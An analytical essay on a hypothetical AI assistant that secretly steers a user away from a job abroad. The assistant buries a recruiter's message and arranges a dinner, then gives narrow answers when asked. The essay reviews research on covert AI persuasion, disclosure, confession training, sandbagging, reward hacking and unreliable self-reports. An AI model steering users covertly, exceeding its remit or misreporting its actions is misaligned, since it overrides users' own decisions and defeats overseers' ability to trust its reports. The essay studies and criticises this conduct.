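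People can also care deeply about a choice without having a settled preference. A person can be unable to decide about a feeding tube because both prospects frighten her, and Mara can be torn between her sister and her career because both matter so much to her. A small push can then decide the question, and although the person may find reasons to accept either outcome, she has lost the chance to decide for herself.

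The other possibility is that the steering made people like what they chose. Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse (2021), in *The Effects of Nudges*, used a default to get people to complete a longer questionnaire. The default still affected the same decision a day later, when it was no longer in place. People's attitudes to the task had changed, which may partly explain why the effect lasted. A default that favoured healthier food had no such lasting effect, so steering doesn't always make people like what they chose. When it does, their approval has the same problem as that of the patient whose psychiatrist changed her beliefs.

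The note-taking results count against the idea that people simply liked what the default gave them. People with a settled preference for an upgraded flat should have chosen it whether or not they first wrote down the case for the standard one, yet the notes removed nearly half of the default's effect. By contrast, *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a trial in which hospital patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as patients who had to answer on instinct, which suggests their choices were fairly stable. But the trial compared ways of thinking rather than defaults, and its result fits the finding that an extra minute of thought does little unless it makes people consider the alternative.

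The readers' behaviour is harder to interpret. People whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more confident that their book suited them than people who had used the search page. A similar share of both groups valued their book at more than a dollar, as we would expect if most of the catalogue was pleasant enough to read. Jobs in different countries are much less interchangeable than books, so Mara could be reasonably content at home and still have wanted the other life more.

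In the "told next day" case, a second refusal is therefore some evidence that Mara wants to stay, but weaker evidence than it seems. It would be stronger if she could now argue for going as fully as for staying. If she can say only that staying feels right, neither she nor the assistant can tell how much of that feeling the assistant caused.

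## Whether helpful steering has to be secret

The assistant's best excuse for keeping quiet is that telling Mara would have spoiled the benefit. Spelled out, this necessity argument runs as follows.

1. Mara would be better off refusing the job.
2. Steering her would get her to refuse.
3. The steering would not work if she knew about it at the time.
4. No open method would work as well.
5. So the assistant had to keep quiet until she had decided, and could only tell her the truth afterwards.

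If the argument is sound, answering late was as honest as the assistant could be. But the argument supports telling Mara the next day better than waiting for her to ask, because disclosure seems unlikely to undo the effect once she has refused. The assistant might reply that she could still have called the recruiter the next morning. The argument would then allow the assistant to stay silent until the truth was no longer useful to her.

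The third and fourth premises are claims about psychology, and researchers have tested versions of both.

### Bovens's conjecture

The third premise goes back to Bovens, who wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". He suggests that rearranging the food in a cafeteria may be less successful if the cafeteria tells students it did so to improve their diets. He adds that even the tricks we play on ourselves work best when we can forget about them.

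Bovens's main example is car radios. People buying a car will often add an expensive radio, but they would never pay that much for the same radio the next day. Once someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. He admits that some will do this by skipping the radio, and others by deciding that it must be worth buying the next day too.

This was a conjecture, and his reason for it is a problem for the necessity argument. Bovens thinks people correct themselves because they were acting on something they don't regard as a reason. If Mara would have changed her mind on learning why the recruiter's message was so far down, secrecy protected the assistant's plan from her judgement. If she would have refused the job anyway, secrecy was unnecessary.

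That leaves cases where a person agrees with the aim, but knowing about the steering would still stop it from working. For example, a coach might hide the number of laps left from a runner, but she can agree to this beforehand. The necessity argument is stronger for someone who would reject a good suggestion only because she dislikes being pushed, so it works in Mara's case only if she would do that.

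### Telling people about nudges

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications that compared covert nudges with nudges accompanied by a message disclosing them. Together, the publications reported 117 effects from nearly 16,000 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on perceptions, such as whether people felt the nudge threatened their freedom or how they viewed whoever was behind it.

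The evidence is too weak to conclude that openness makes nudges work better. Small studies with striking results are more likely to get published, and two standard corrections for this brought the estimate to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. Effects from studies that registered their plans in advance averaged only 0.04. Some disclosures explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which may account for some of the largest effects. When Bruns and colleagues looked separately at studies that included a group without any nudge, they found no significant difference in how far open and covert nudges changed what people did.

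A safer conclusion is that openness did no noticeable harm on average. This counts against the assumption that helpful steering has to be secret.

But the evidence covers a narrow range of nudges. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, or 88%, and only two effects come from field studies. A default can still work when people are told about it, because accepting it still saves effort and people may take it as a recommendation. By contrast, a note telling Mara where the recruiter's message was would send her straight to it. The closest evidence in the meta-analysis is nine effects on behaviour from nudges that change the information people get. Disclosure made no clear difference to those either (−0.06), but those nudges mostly made information easier to find or understand, whereas the assistant made it harder to find.

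The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so disclosure may help some nudges and hurt others. The influencer's reason for being open seems to matter. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, asked online participants to choose a study to complete from five categories of length. The 11-to-13-minute category was preselected, and all five paid the same. Some participants read an explanation of the default's purpose, with a statement that the law required the explanation. Others read the same explanation with a statement that the researchers were giving it voluntarily.

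| Share keeping the default | No explanation | Explanation required by law | Explanation volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 60.7% | 56.7% | 94.3% |
| Second study | 44.4% | 52.5% | 71.4% |

The first study exaggerates the difference, because the volunteered notice was in large print with a bright border, and about twice as many people understood it. The second study made both notices equally prominent, and volunteering the notice still helped, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

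Paunov and colleagues warn that openness may stop working if the purpose of the steering conflicts with people's interests or deep convictions. People also have to believe that the disclosure is voluntary, which they may not if it comes from a company. The researchers in these studies wanted a few minutes of help, which most people don't strongly object to, but Mara may well have strongly objected to staying at home.

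### Stealth against open argument

According to the fourth premise, no open method would work as well. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* seems to contradict this. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly chose some of these people to spend the next eight weeks using a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation about basic income that was obviously meant to persuade them.

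Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect corresponds to a shift of 1 percentage point and the overt effect to a shift of 21.

The stealth chatbot had few chances to argue, though, so this was not a clean comparison of secrecy and openness. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged everyone to talk about economics. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt group. Velez and colleagues conclude that openings were scarce and that passing remarks persuade people less than a sustained argument.

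An earlier test on the same platform supports the first part of this explanation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to stress the benefits for mental health. Those people's attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations relative to people who got a balanced account, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when the subject is certain to come up.

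That is worrying for Mara, because an assistant that sorts her mail doesn't have to wait for her to mention the job.

Even so, the experiment shows a drawback of secrecy that the necessity argument leaves out. To avoid suspicion, the stealth chatbot could raise its subject only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. People were still slightly more likely than the control group to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. An adviser that is open about its aim can make its whole case and answer objections. Mara's assistant never tried telling her why it thought she would be unhappy abroad, so it has no basis for saying that this would have failed.

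Participants had agreed at the start to possible persuasion, but the paper doesn't describe a debriefing. We therefore can't tell from it whether they minded that their assistant had spent eight weeks arguing against them, or whether they would have preferred to know.

### An adviser with a harmful aim

Secrecy mattered much more when people had good reason to reject the adviser. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions.

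After the third reply, an interface called DISARM showed about half of the participants a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each reply that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Participants could click to read how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the chatbot was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The interface could show the chatbot's tactics and aims because the chatbot had to choose them before writing each reply. When the researchers used a separate model to identify them from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with human judgements.

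So here the steering did work much better in the dark. This doesn't help the necessity argument, since what openness spoiled was harmful.

The experiment also offers some evidence that learning the chatbot's hidden aim late doesn't put people in the same position as learning it during the conversation. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone the aim and asked them to rate the chatbot's advice again. People who had seen the disclosures during the conversation still judged the advice more harshly than those who had just found out. But the researchers didn't measure the original belief again, so we can't say how much of the 15.3 points the late explanation removed.

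### Is it the aim that matters?

One explanation that would fit many of these results is that an influencer loses little by being open when people find the aim acceptable, but loses a lot when they don't. For example, you may be happy to leave a box ticked after learning that researchers ticked it because they wanted a few minutes of your time. But you stop trusting an adviser once you learn that it wants you to gamble with your savings.

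*Nudgeability*, a review by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), gives the account some indirect support. It finds that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges, but that nudges tend to fail when they conflict with what people already want. For example, a default that put part of people's tax refunds into savings had no effect on those who had already planned how to spend the money. Most of the nudges in the review promoted things that many people favour at least a little, such as eating healthily or reducing plastic waste. If the account is right, disclosure should do little to weaken these nudges.

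The support is only indirect because people with firm preferences resisted the nudges without any disclosure. This shows their preferences mattered, but not that openness would have weakened the nudges more. The review also supports the suspicion that undecided people are the easiest to steer. If Mara was torn about the job, she may not have settled whether the assistant's aim was acceptable, so the account offers the least guidance about people like her.

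Other results don't fit it well. The warnings and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had little clear effect, even though presumably few readers wanted a chatbot to promote a seller's titles.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The only difference was what people learned about the chatbot beforehand. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, because nearly everyone had realised it was one anyway. When people also read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and saw its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

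Campaigning for a policy with facts is hardly sinister, yet disclosure halved the effect. The account also suggests that people who already liked the policy should have minded the disclosure less, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence of this, at least in how angry people became or how much they argued back in their heads.

A defender of the account can point out that the disclosure revealed both the campaign's aim and the chatbot's instructions not to admit that it was trying to persuade people. People may have accepted the aim but objected to the concealment. An assistant that had never planned to hide anything would have had no such instructions to reveal.

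It is also unclear whether the missing 6.3 points were a loss to anyone but the campaign. People who knew the chatbot's goal looked harder for flaws in what it told them. They were right to do so if its claims were one-sided. But if the claims were accurate and balanced, the disclosure may have made people too suspicious of them, which would give the necessity argument some support.

The three experiments in which disclosure made a clear difference look at first like a neat confirmation of the account.

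| Experiment | Aim | Method | What people learned | Effect without and with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paunov and colleagues, second study | Getting people to choose a study of 11 to 13 minutes | An option selected in advance | Why it was selected, from researchers who volunteered the explanation | 44% and 71% kept the default |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Winning support for a policy | Facts and evidence | The goal, the instructions and the planned concealment | 12.6 and 6.3 points |
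| Smith and colleagues | Something harmful to the user | Manipulative tactics | The tactics and the hidden aims, reply by reply | 15.3 and 3.3 points |

With each row, the aim gets harder to accept and disclosure weakens the influence more. But the method and the content of the disclosure also change, and the first experiment measured a choice while the other two measured opinions. People in the last experiment might have discounted flattery just as heavily if it had served a good cause. The word "manipulative" on a label may be enough to put people off, whatever the aim.

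### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the aim and the disclosure independently while keeping the method the same. Two experiments have each varied one of these. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave a chatbot identical covert instructions with either a harmful aim or a helpful one, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. Smith and colleagues adapted that chatbot and varied the disclosure, but used only harmful aims. Combining the designs would give four groups: a helpful or harmful aim, each with or without disclosure during the conversation.

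The participants should judge which aims are acceptable, since the account is about what they would accept. They could rate a list of possible aims a few days earlier, mixed in with other questions. Showing some participants only the aim and others only the tactics would also help, because an assistant could disclose either one alone.

If the account is right, disclosure should remove most of the influence when people reject the aim and very little when they accept it. Suppose it removed 12 points in the first case and 2 in the second. If people's answers varied about as much as they did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, a study with about 180 people in each of four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is about 720 people in total, which is feasible. Harmful aims produced larger shifts than helpful ones in the earlier work, so researchers should compare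 the share of the influence that disclosure removes as well as the number of points.

The researchers could test the fourth premise of the necessity argument directly by adding a fifth group, whose chatbot would use no manipulative tactics, state its recommendation at the start, and argue for it. Some months later, they could ask everyone how their decisions had turned out. Without this follow-up, they would know how much openness reduces the chatbot's influence, but not whether people benefit less as a result.

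If the account is right, an assistant can tell Mara about an aim she accepts and lose little influence. If she rejects the aim, secrecy only helps the assistant get its way. The argument that secrecy is necessary would be stronger if disclosure weakened good and bad influence equally, because the assistant could then truthfully say that openness weakens its good influence, though Mara might still prefer openness.

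## Whether people ask, and whether the AI's answer can be relied on

So far, the example has assumed that Mara noticed something odd about her week, asked the right question, and got a full and true answer. Disclosure on request protects a person only when all three happen. Experiments suggest that many people never suspect they are being steered, and that even a model with no reason to lie can be wrong about what it did or why.

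### Suspecting anything at all

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI adviser about hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. One group got a neutral adviser, a second got one with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third got one with the same kind of aim plus a set of established manipulation tactics.

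PNAS published the experiment in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with hidden aims raised people's odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The shift reached as much as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

| Adviser | Purchases: called it helpful | Purchases: mentioned a hidden motive | Emotional problems: called it helpful | Emotional problems: mentioned a hidden motive |
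|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% | 87.2% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 13.2% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

Nobody asked participants whether the adviser had a hidden motive, so some may have suspected one and not mentioned it. For purchases, at least a few people noticed a motive and still called the adviser helpful, since the two shares in the bottom row add up to more than 100%.

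The tactics didn't reliably make the steering more effective, but for purchases they doubled the share of people who mentioned a motive. An influencer who wanted to avoid questions would do better not to use these tactics. Software that looks for them may not help much. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested four automated manipulation detectors on real conversations, and what they flagged was unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

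People also often miss advertising, which is a milder case. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people everyday tasks to do with a chatbot. For about two thirds of them, the chatbot included personalised product recommendations in its replies. Most of these people noticed the products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned certain online courses simply because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants whose replies carried a small "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the readers noticed that an unlabelled chatbot was promoting certain titles.

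In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) also report that many people preferred chatbot replies that contained advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful, although the advertisements made the chatbot slightly worse at many tasks. So a person can't take her satisfaction with an assistant as a sign that it isn't steering her.

People may not become more cautious even when they can see an AI's motive. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

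Mara would have had fewer clues than any of these people. Her assistant made no argument that she could find weak, promoted no product, and had no interest of its own in keeping her at home. Her only clues were a dinner, a family illness and a message further down than usual, and each had an innocent explanation.

### Two questions with different true answers

Suppose Mara does suspect something and asks, "Did you book the dinner?" The assistant can truthfully say, "Yes, your friend was free that evening." If she asks, "Were you trying to keep me here?", the true answer is yes. Both answers are literally true, but after the first she may stop wondering about that week. She is also more likely to ask the first question, because she can see the dinner in her calendar but would have to have guessed the plan already to ask the second.

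In Tang and colleagues' advertising experiment, only four people clicked the "Sponsored" link, while roughly 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One of those who asked complained afterwards that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise and had misled them with a "technically true thing". The denial may have been true, since the researchers had only simulated the advertisers, but the participant presumably wanted to know whether someone had told the chatbot to promote products.

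The wording of a request also affects what models disclose about their own work. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that, when a model's tools fail, its reports are less deceptive if it has been given a task-specific instruction to report problems. But whoever writes that instruction has to know roughly what to ask about.

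A duty to answer fully would help with this. If Mara asked about anything the assistant had arranged to influence her, it would have to name the decision it had in mind, the result it wanted, and everything else it did for the same purpose. If she asked whether it had booked the dinner, it would also have to tell her what it did with the inbox and the morning summary. In a passage quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and list "concealment of relevant facts" and "selective emphasis" among the ways it might do so. An answer only about the dinner would conceal a relevant fact and steer Mara away from her next question.

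An assistant wouldn't have to attach a full history to every answer about a restaurant, because the duty covers only arrangements it made to influence Mara, and it can identify those if it knows its own reasons. A more serious problem is that the duty seems to depend arbitrarily on her asking. She might ask about the dinner only because she has forgotten the restaurant's name. If that entitles her to the full history, it is hard to see why she wasn't entitled to it the day before.

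### Training a model to confess

Developers have recently tried to train models to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known attempt, which used a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.

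In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and gradually learns to produce answers that score well. If a single score covered both the task and the confession, a model that had cheated might score highest by hiding it. OpenAI therefore scored the confession separately, only for honesty, and didn't count that score toward the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty.

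OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke its instructions and failed to confess was 4.4%. This rate covers all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misdeeds. The model could have misbehaved in 44% of cases and confessed nine times out of ten, or misbehaved in 8.8% and confessed half the time.

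In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model as the judge. The model being trained had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak judge scored its confessions, but these became more honest during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

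Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by saying that telling the truth is usually easier than constructing an elaborate lie, and that a judge can check a specific admission more easily than it can find the fault unaided. A critical reply on LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, points out that this doesn't help when the model says nothing is wrong, because checking that claim is as hard as checking the work. Mara could check "I moved the recruiter's message down" in a minute, but to check "I did nothing else to influence you" she would have to go through everything the assistant did that week.

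The follow-up tests also found a weakness. In one, the model read that its makers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. After confession training, its results on this test seemed to get worse. Barak and colleagues looked at the apparent misses and found that in most of them the model had admitted giving wrong answers but hadn't clearly said that it did so to stay below the threshold. An AI could similarly admit to the dinner without telling her the reason for it.

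They also compared confessions with the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors were often worse at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer when they used the confession instead of the reasoning. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly when asked, but "not to questions we did not know to ask for".

This limitation is serious for covert steering, because in a confession the model reports whether it followed its instructions. Mara's assistant may have had no instruction against arranging her week to influence her, and it might have taken a general instruction to act in her interest as a reason to do so. It could then sincerely report that it had complied with every instruction. These confessions also go to whoever requests them, normally the developer, so someone would still have to tell Mara.

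Other methods also look promising. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on just 770 examples to admit factual mistakes, and the models also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed not to. Detection of these objectives was close to perfect, compared with close to zero without the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

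A model's honesty can also weaken during training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that small models' readiness to admit failure was unstable under reinforcement learning. A technique for preserving that readiness made no detectable difference on average in the smallest model, but in a larger one it cut false claims of success by about 13 percentage points and silence about failure by about 19.

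The business operating an assistant may also tell it not to answer. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether chatbots admit to being AI when a user asks, which is one of the easiest questions a model can be asked about itself. When the operator told them to hide it, every text system tested admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. So a user who relies on an assistant's honesty also relies on its operator to allow it.

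### Lying about a reason and not knowing it

Suppose the assistant tells Mara that it chose that evening only because her friend was free. It may be hiding its real aim, in which case it is lying. Or it may have no accurate access to what produced the booking, and be giving the most plausible reason for a dinner with a friend. Then it isn't being dishonest, but Mara is still misinformed.

People make the second kind of mistake too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often explain their actions from general beliefs about how decisions work rather than from insight into what moved them. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen were sincere. A fluent explanation from a person or a model is therefore weak evidence that the speaker knows the reason.

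*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models can observe their own states. In one experiment, a model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. But when researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

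*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if its report is accurate and arises from the process it describes. The experimenters trained models to have certain preferences, inferred those preferences from the models' choices, and asked about them in a separate conversation. The models learned to act on the preferences much earlier in training than they learned to report them accurately. An assistant could therefore learn to steer users toward staying near their families before it could accurately report doing so.

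Training may narrow this gap. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain their own behaviour kept describing it accurately as it changed, even though the explanations they trained on stayed the same. But when *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave on everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements, their answers only partly matched what they did.

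An AI's expression of remorse is weak evidence that it understands its own behaviour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess an author's age and then explain their guesses after learning the truth. Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, but in its separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. If Mara's assistant says it was wrong to put its own view of her happiness first, it may only be producing the kind of apology that usually follows a complaint.

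Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four of these traits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no planted fault that gave a detailed and sinister confession, but the question had supplied much of its content. "Were you trying to keep me here?" is also a leading question, so a bare yes is weaker evidence than it seems. An answer is more convincing if it mentions the inbox, which Mara hadn't asked about and can check.

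She can check what the assistant did much more easily than why it did it. Models also misreport their actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 sessions with coding agents. But her calendar and mail records would expose a false statement about the dinner or the message. They wouldn't show whether the assistant booked the dinner to cheer her up or to keep her from rereading the offer.

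Lying and lacking access also call for different fixes. Rewarding honesty separately gives a model less incentive to lie, but it can't make the model report what it can't access. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood its instructions or hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If that also holds for assistants, the false answers that remain after such training will mostly be sincere, and looking for signs of lying won't detect them.

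### How many steered people would learn the truth

Suppose that 20% of the people an assistant steers suspect something, that half of those ask, and that 90% of the answers they get are true and complete. These rates are invented, but the first isn't far from the shares who mentioned a hidden motive to Sabour and colleagues. The share who learn the truth is the product of the three:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%.

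The other 91% either never find out or get an incomplete answer. Making every answer complete would raise the fully informed share from 9% to only 10%, whereas doubling the share who suspect something would raise it to 18%. So if answers are already this good, making the assistant more honest does little for the people it steers. If only 30% of answers were complete, the fully informed share would fall to 3%.

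The 9% also includes people who, like Mara, ask too late. If a third of the 9% ask while they can still change their decision, disclosure on request protects 3% of steered people.

This weakens any version of the second view that relies on people's ability to protect themselves, such as Bovens's idea that a watchful person could unmask the influence. That ability is little use to someone who has no reason to be watchful and who may get a narrow or mistaken answer if she asks. The purest form of the view isn't refuted, because it requires only that the assistant be willing to defend its steering openly, and the assistant is just as willing to answer the 91% as the 9%.

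A defender can reply that a few watchful people are enough. If an assistant steers a million users, 90,000 of them will learn the truth at these rates, and some will tell their friends or a journalist. A company that expects this has a strong reason not to build an assistant whose steering it couldn't defend. This is a good reply when the steering takes the same form for everyone. It is weaker when the assistant steers one person by using her sister and another by using his debts, because a user who reads about Mara's dinner still won't know what to look for in her own case.

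The defender can also point out that an assistant steers the same person many times. If Mara had an independent 9% chance of learning the truth on each of ten occasions, she would have a 61% chance of learning it at least once (1 − 0.91¹⁰), and could then ask about everything else. But the chances aren't independent, since someone who trusts her assistant completely may miss all ten. She may also discover only something minor, such as a rearranged lunch, when it is too late to get the job.

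The most practical reply is that people can ask without suspecting anything. Mara could ask the assistant every Sunday, "Did you try to influence any of my decisions this week, and how?" If everyone did this, 90% would learn the truth at the invented rate, and so broad a question would leave less room for narrow answers. But people will do this only if someone has told them that their assistant might be steering them, and a company willing to tell them that could just as easily have the assistant send its answer every Sunday without being asked.

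## Rules for disclosure, and how to test an AI against them

Rules for disclosure have to cover when the assistant speaks up as well as how honestly it answers. A report every Sunday, for example, would not help Mara if the recruiter's deadline fell on a Thursday. The table applies each view to the five variants of her case.

| Variant | First view: hidden steering is wrong | Second view: willingness to own up is enough | Third view: later approval counts | Fourth view: general permission and a full account | Fifth view: an admission only helps |
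|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told before | Acceptable if she agrees | Acceptable | Acceptable if she agrees | Acceptable if she agrees | Nothing to admit |
| Told at the time | Mostly acceptable, though asking would be better | Acceptable | Acceptable if she doesn't mind | Acceptable if her permission covers it | Little to apologise for |
| Told next day | Wrong | Acceptable if it would defend each arrangement to her | Acceptable only if she then doesn't mind | Acceptable only if her permission covered a decision this big | Wrong, but she may get the job back |
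| Told on asking | Wrong | Same as next day | Same as next day | Wrong, because the account must come unasked | Wrong, and mostly too late to repair |
| Never told | Wrong | Same as next day | Wrong, unless being disposed to approve is enough | Wrong | Wrong, with no repair |

The last column gives the verdict on the steering itself, based on the argument from consent. All five views allow "told before", and only the second also allows "never told".

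### Five rules

Most of the views can support the following rules, though for different reasons.

1. The assistant asks before steering someone if the aim is its own or its maker's, or if the decision matters a lot to her.
2. For small arrangements that are easy to undo, general permission is enough, as long as she gave it knowingly and can withdraw it.
3. If it has steered her without permission, it tells her unasked, while she can still change her choice.
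4. When she asks about any part of the steering, it tells her all of it, including the aim.
5. It offers to help undo the result and leaves the decision to her.

In "told before", the assistant follows all the rules. In "told at the time", it breaks the first rule but does little harm, since Mara can cancel the dinner. In "told next day", it breaks the first and keeps the third. In "told on asking", it can fully keep only the fourth, because little can be undone by then. In "never told", it breaks the first and third, and nobody has tested it on the fourth.

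The first two rules require distinguishing large decisions from small ones. Decisions about a job, a home, medical treatment, a close relationship or a big purchase should count as large whatever the assistant thinks. For anything else, it can consider how hard it would be for her to reverse the result. Small arrangements add up, so it should count a repeated one as large.

The third rule requires the assistant to know when a choice becomes final. Job offers have deadlines and shops have return periods, but nobody knows exactly when a neglected friendship becomes impossible to repair. When the assistant doesn't know how long a person has to change her mind, it should disclose the steering at once.

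### Who would dispute them

The first rule is the most contested. A hard paternalist will say that steering does the most good in large decisions, so the rule forbids it where people need it most. Under Chwang's argument, the assistant may also act without asking if it has good reason to expect that the person won't mind. Someone who holds the second view may think the assistant needn't ask if it would happily defend what it did. None of these positions gives much reason to defend steering for the maker's profit, so that half of the rule is easier to defend than the half about high stakes.

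The second rule can be criticised as too weak or too strict. Susser wants organisations to be open about what their adaptive software is meant to achieve, and a general permission that doesn't specify the occasions falls short of that. Lichtenberg would probably find even general permission excessive for something as small as the position of a signature box.

The third rule conflicts with the purest form of the second view, which doesn't require the assistant to volunteer anything. A paternalist may also reject the rule, because Mara might call the recruiter.

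Hardly anyone disputes the fourth rule openly, though Sidgwick might have made exceptions and a company's lawyers might prefer vaguer answers. The fifth rule is harder to accept for anyone who thinks the steering was right, because they see no damage to undo. They can still support it as ordinary service, since an assistant that writes Mara's letters should write this one too if she wants it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

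OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, prohibits steering users in pursuit of an agenda. When OpenAI presented an early 2025 version, it said its models should empower people to make their own best decisions, as a high-integrity assistant would.

The latest version is dated 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. That could be dangerous for Mara, because an assistant that looks past her literal instructions might conclude that she truly wants to stay at home.

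The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this problem directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own and risks paternalism. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the chance that they'll regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

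That passage describes the assistant's mistake almost exactly. It allows the assistant to tell Mara that she may be unhappy abroad, but not to act on that forecast secretly. It also rules out the third view's appeal to what she would have said.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier contains a "red line" for all its models, a promise not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed. They are broad promises about what OpenAI will let people do with its models, and its rules for agents apply more directly to Mara's week.

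OpenAI added those rules in September 2025. The *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant who works within an agreed scope. In the 2025 version, the scope determines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant has to stay within the scope even if it thinks going beyond it would be best for the user. For example, if someone is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Arranging a dinner with a friend to keep Mara from rereading an offer looks like the same kind of overreach.

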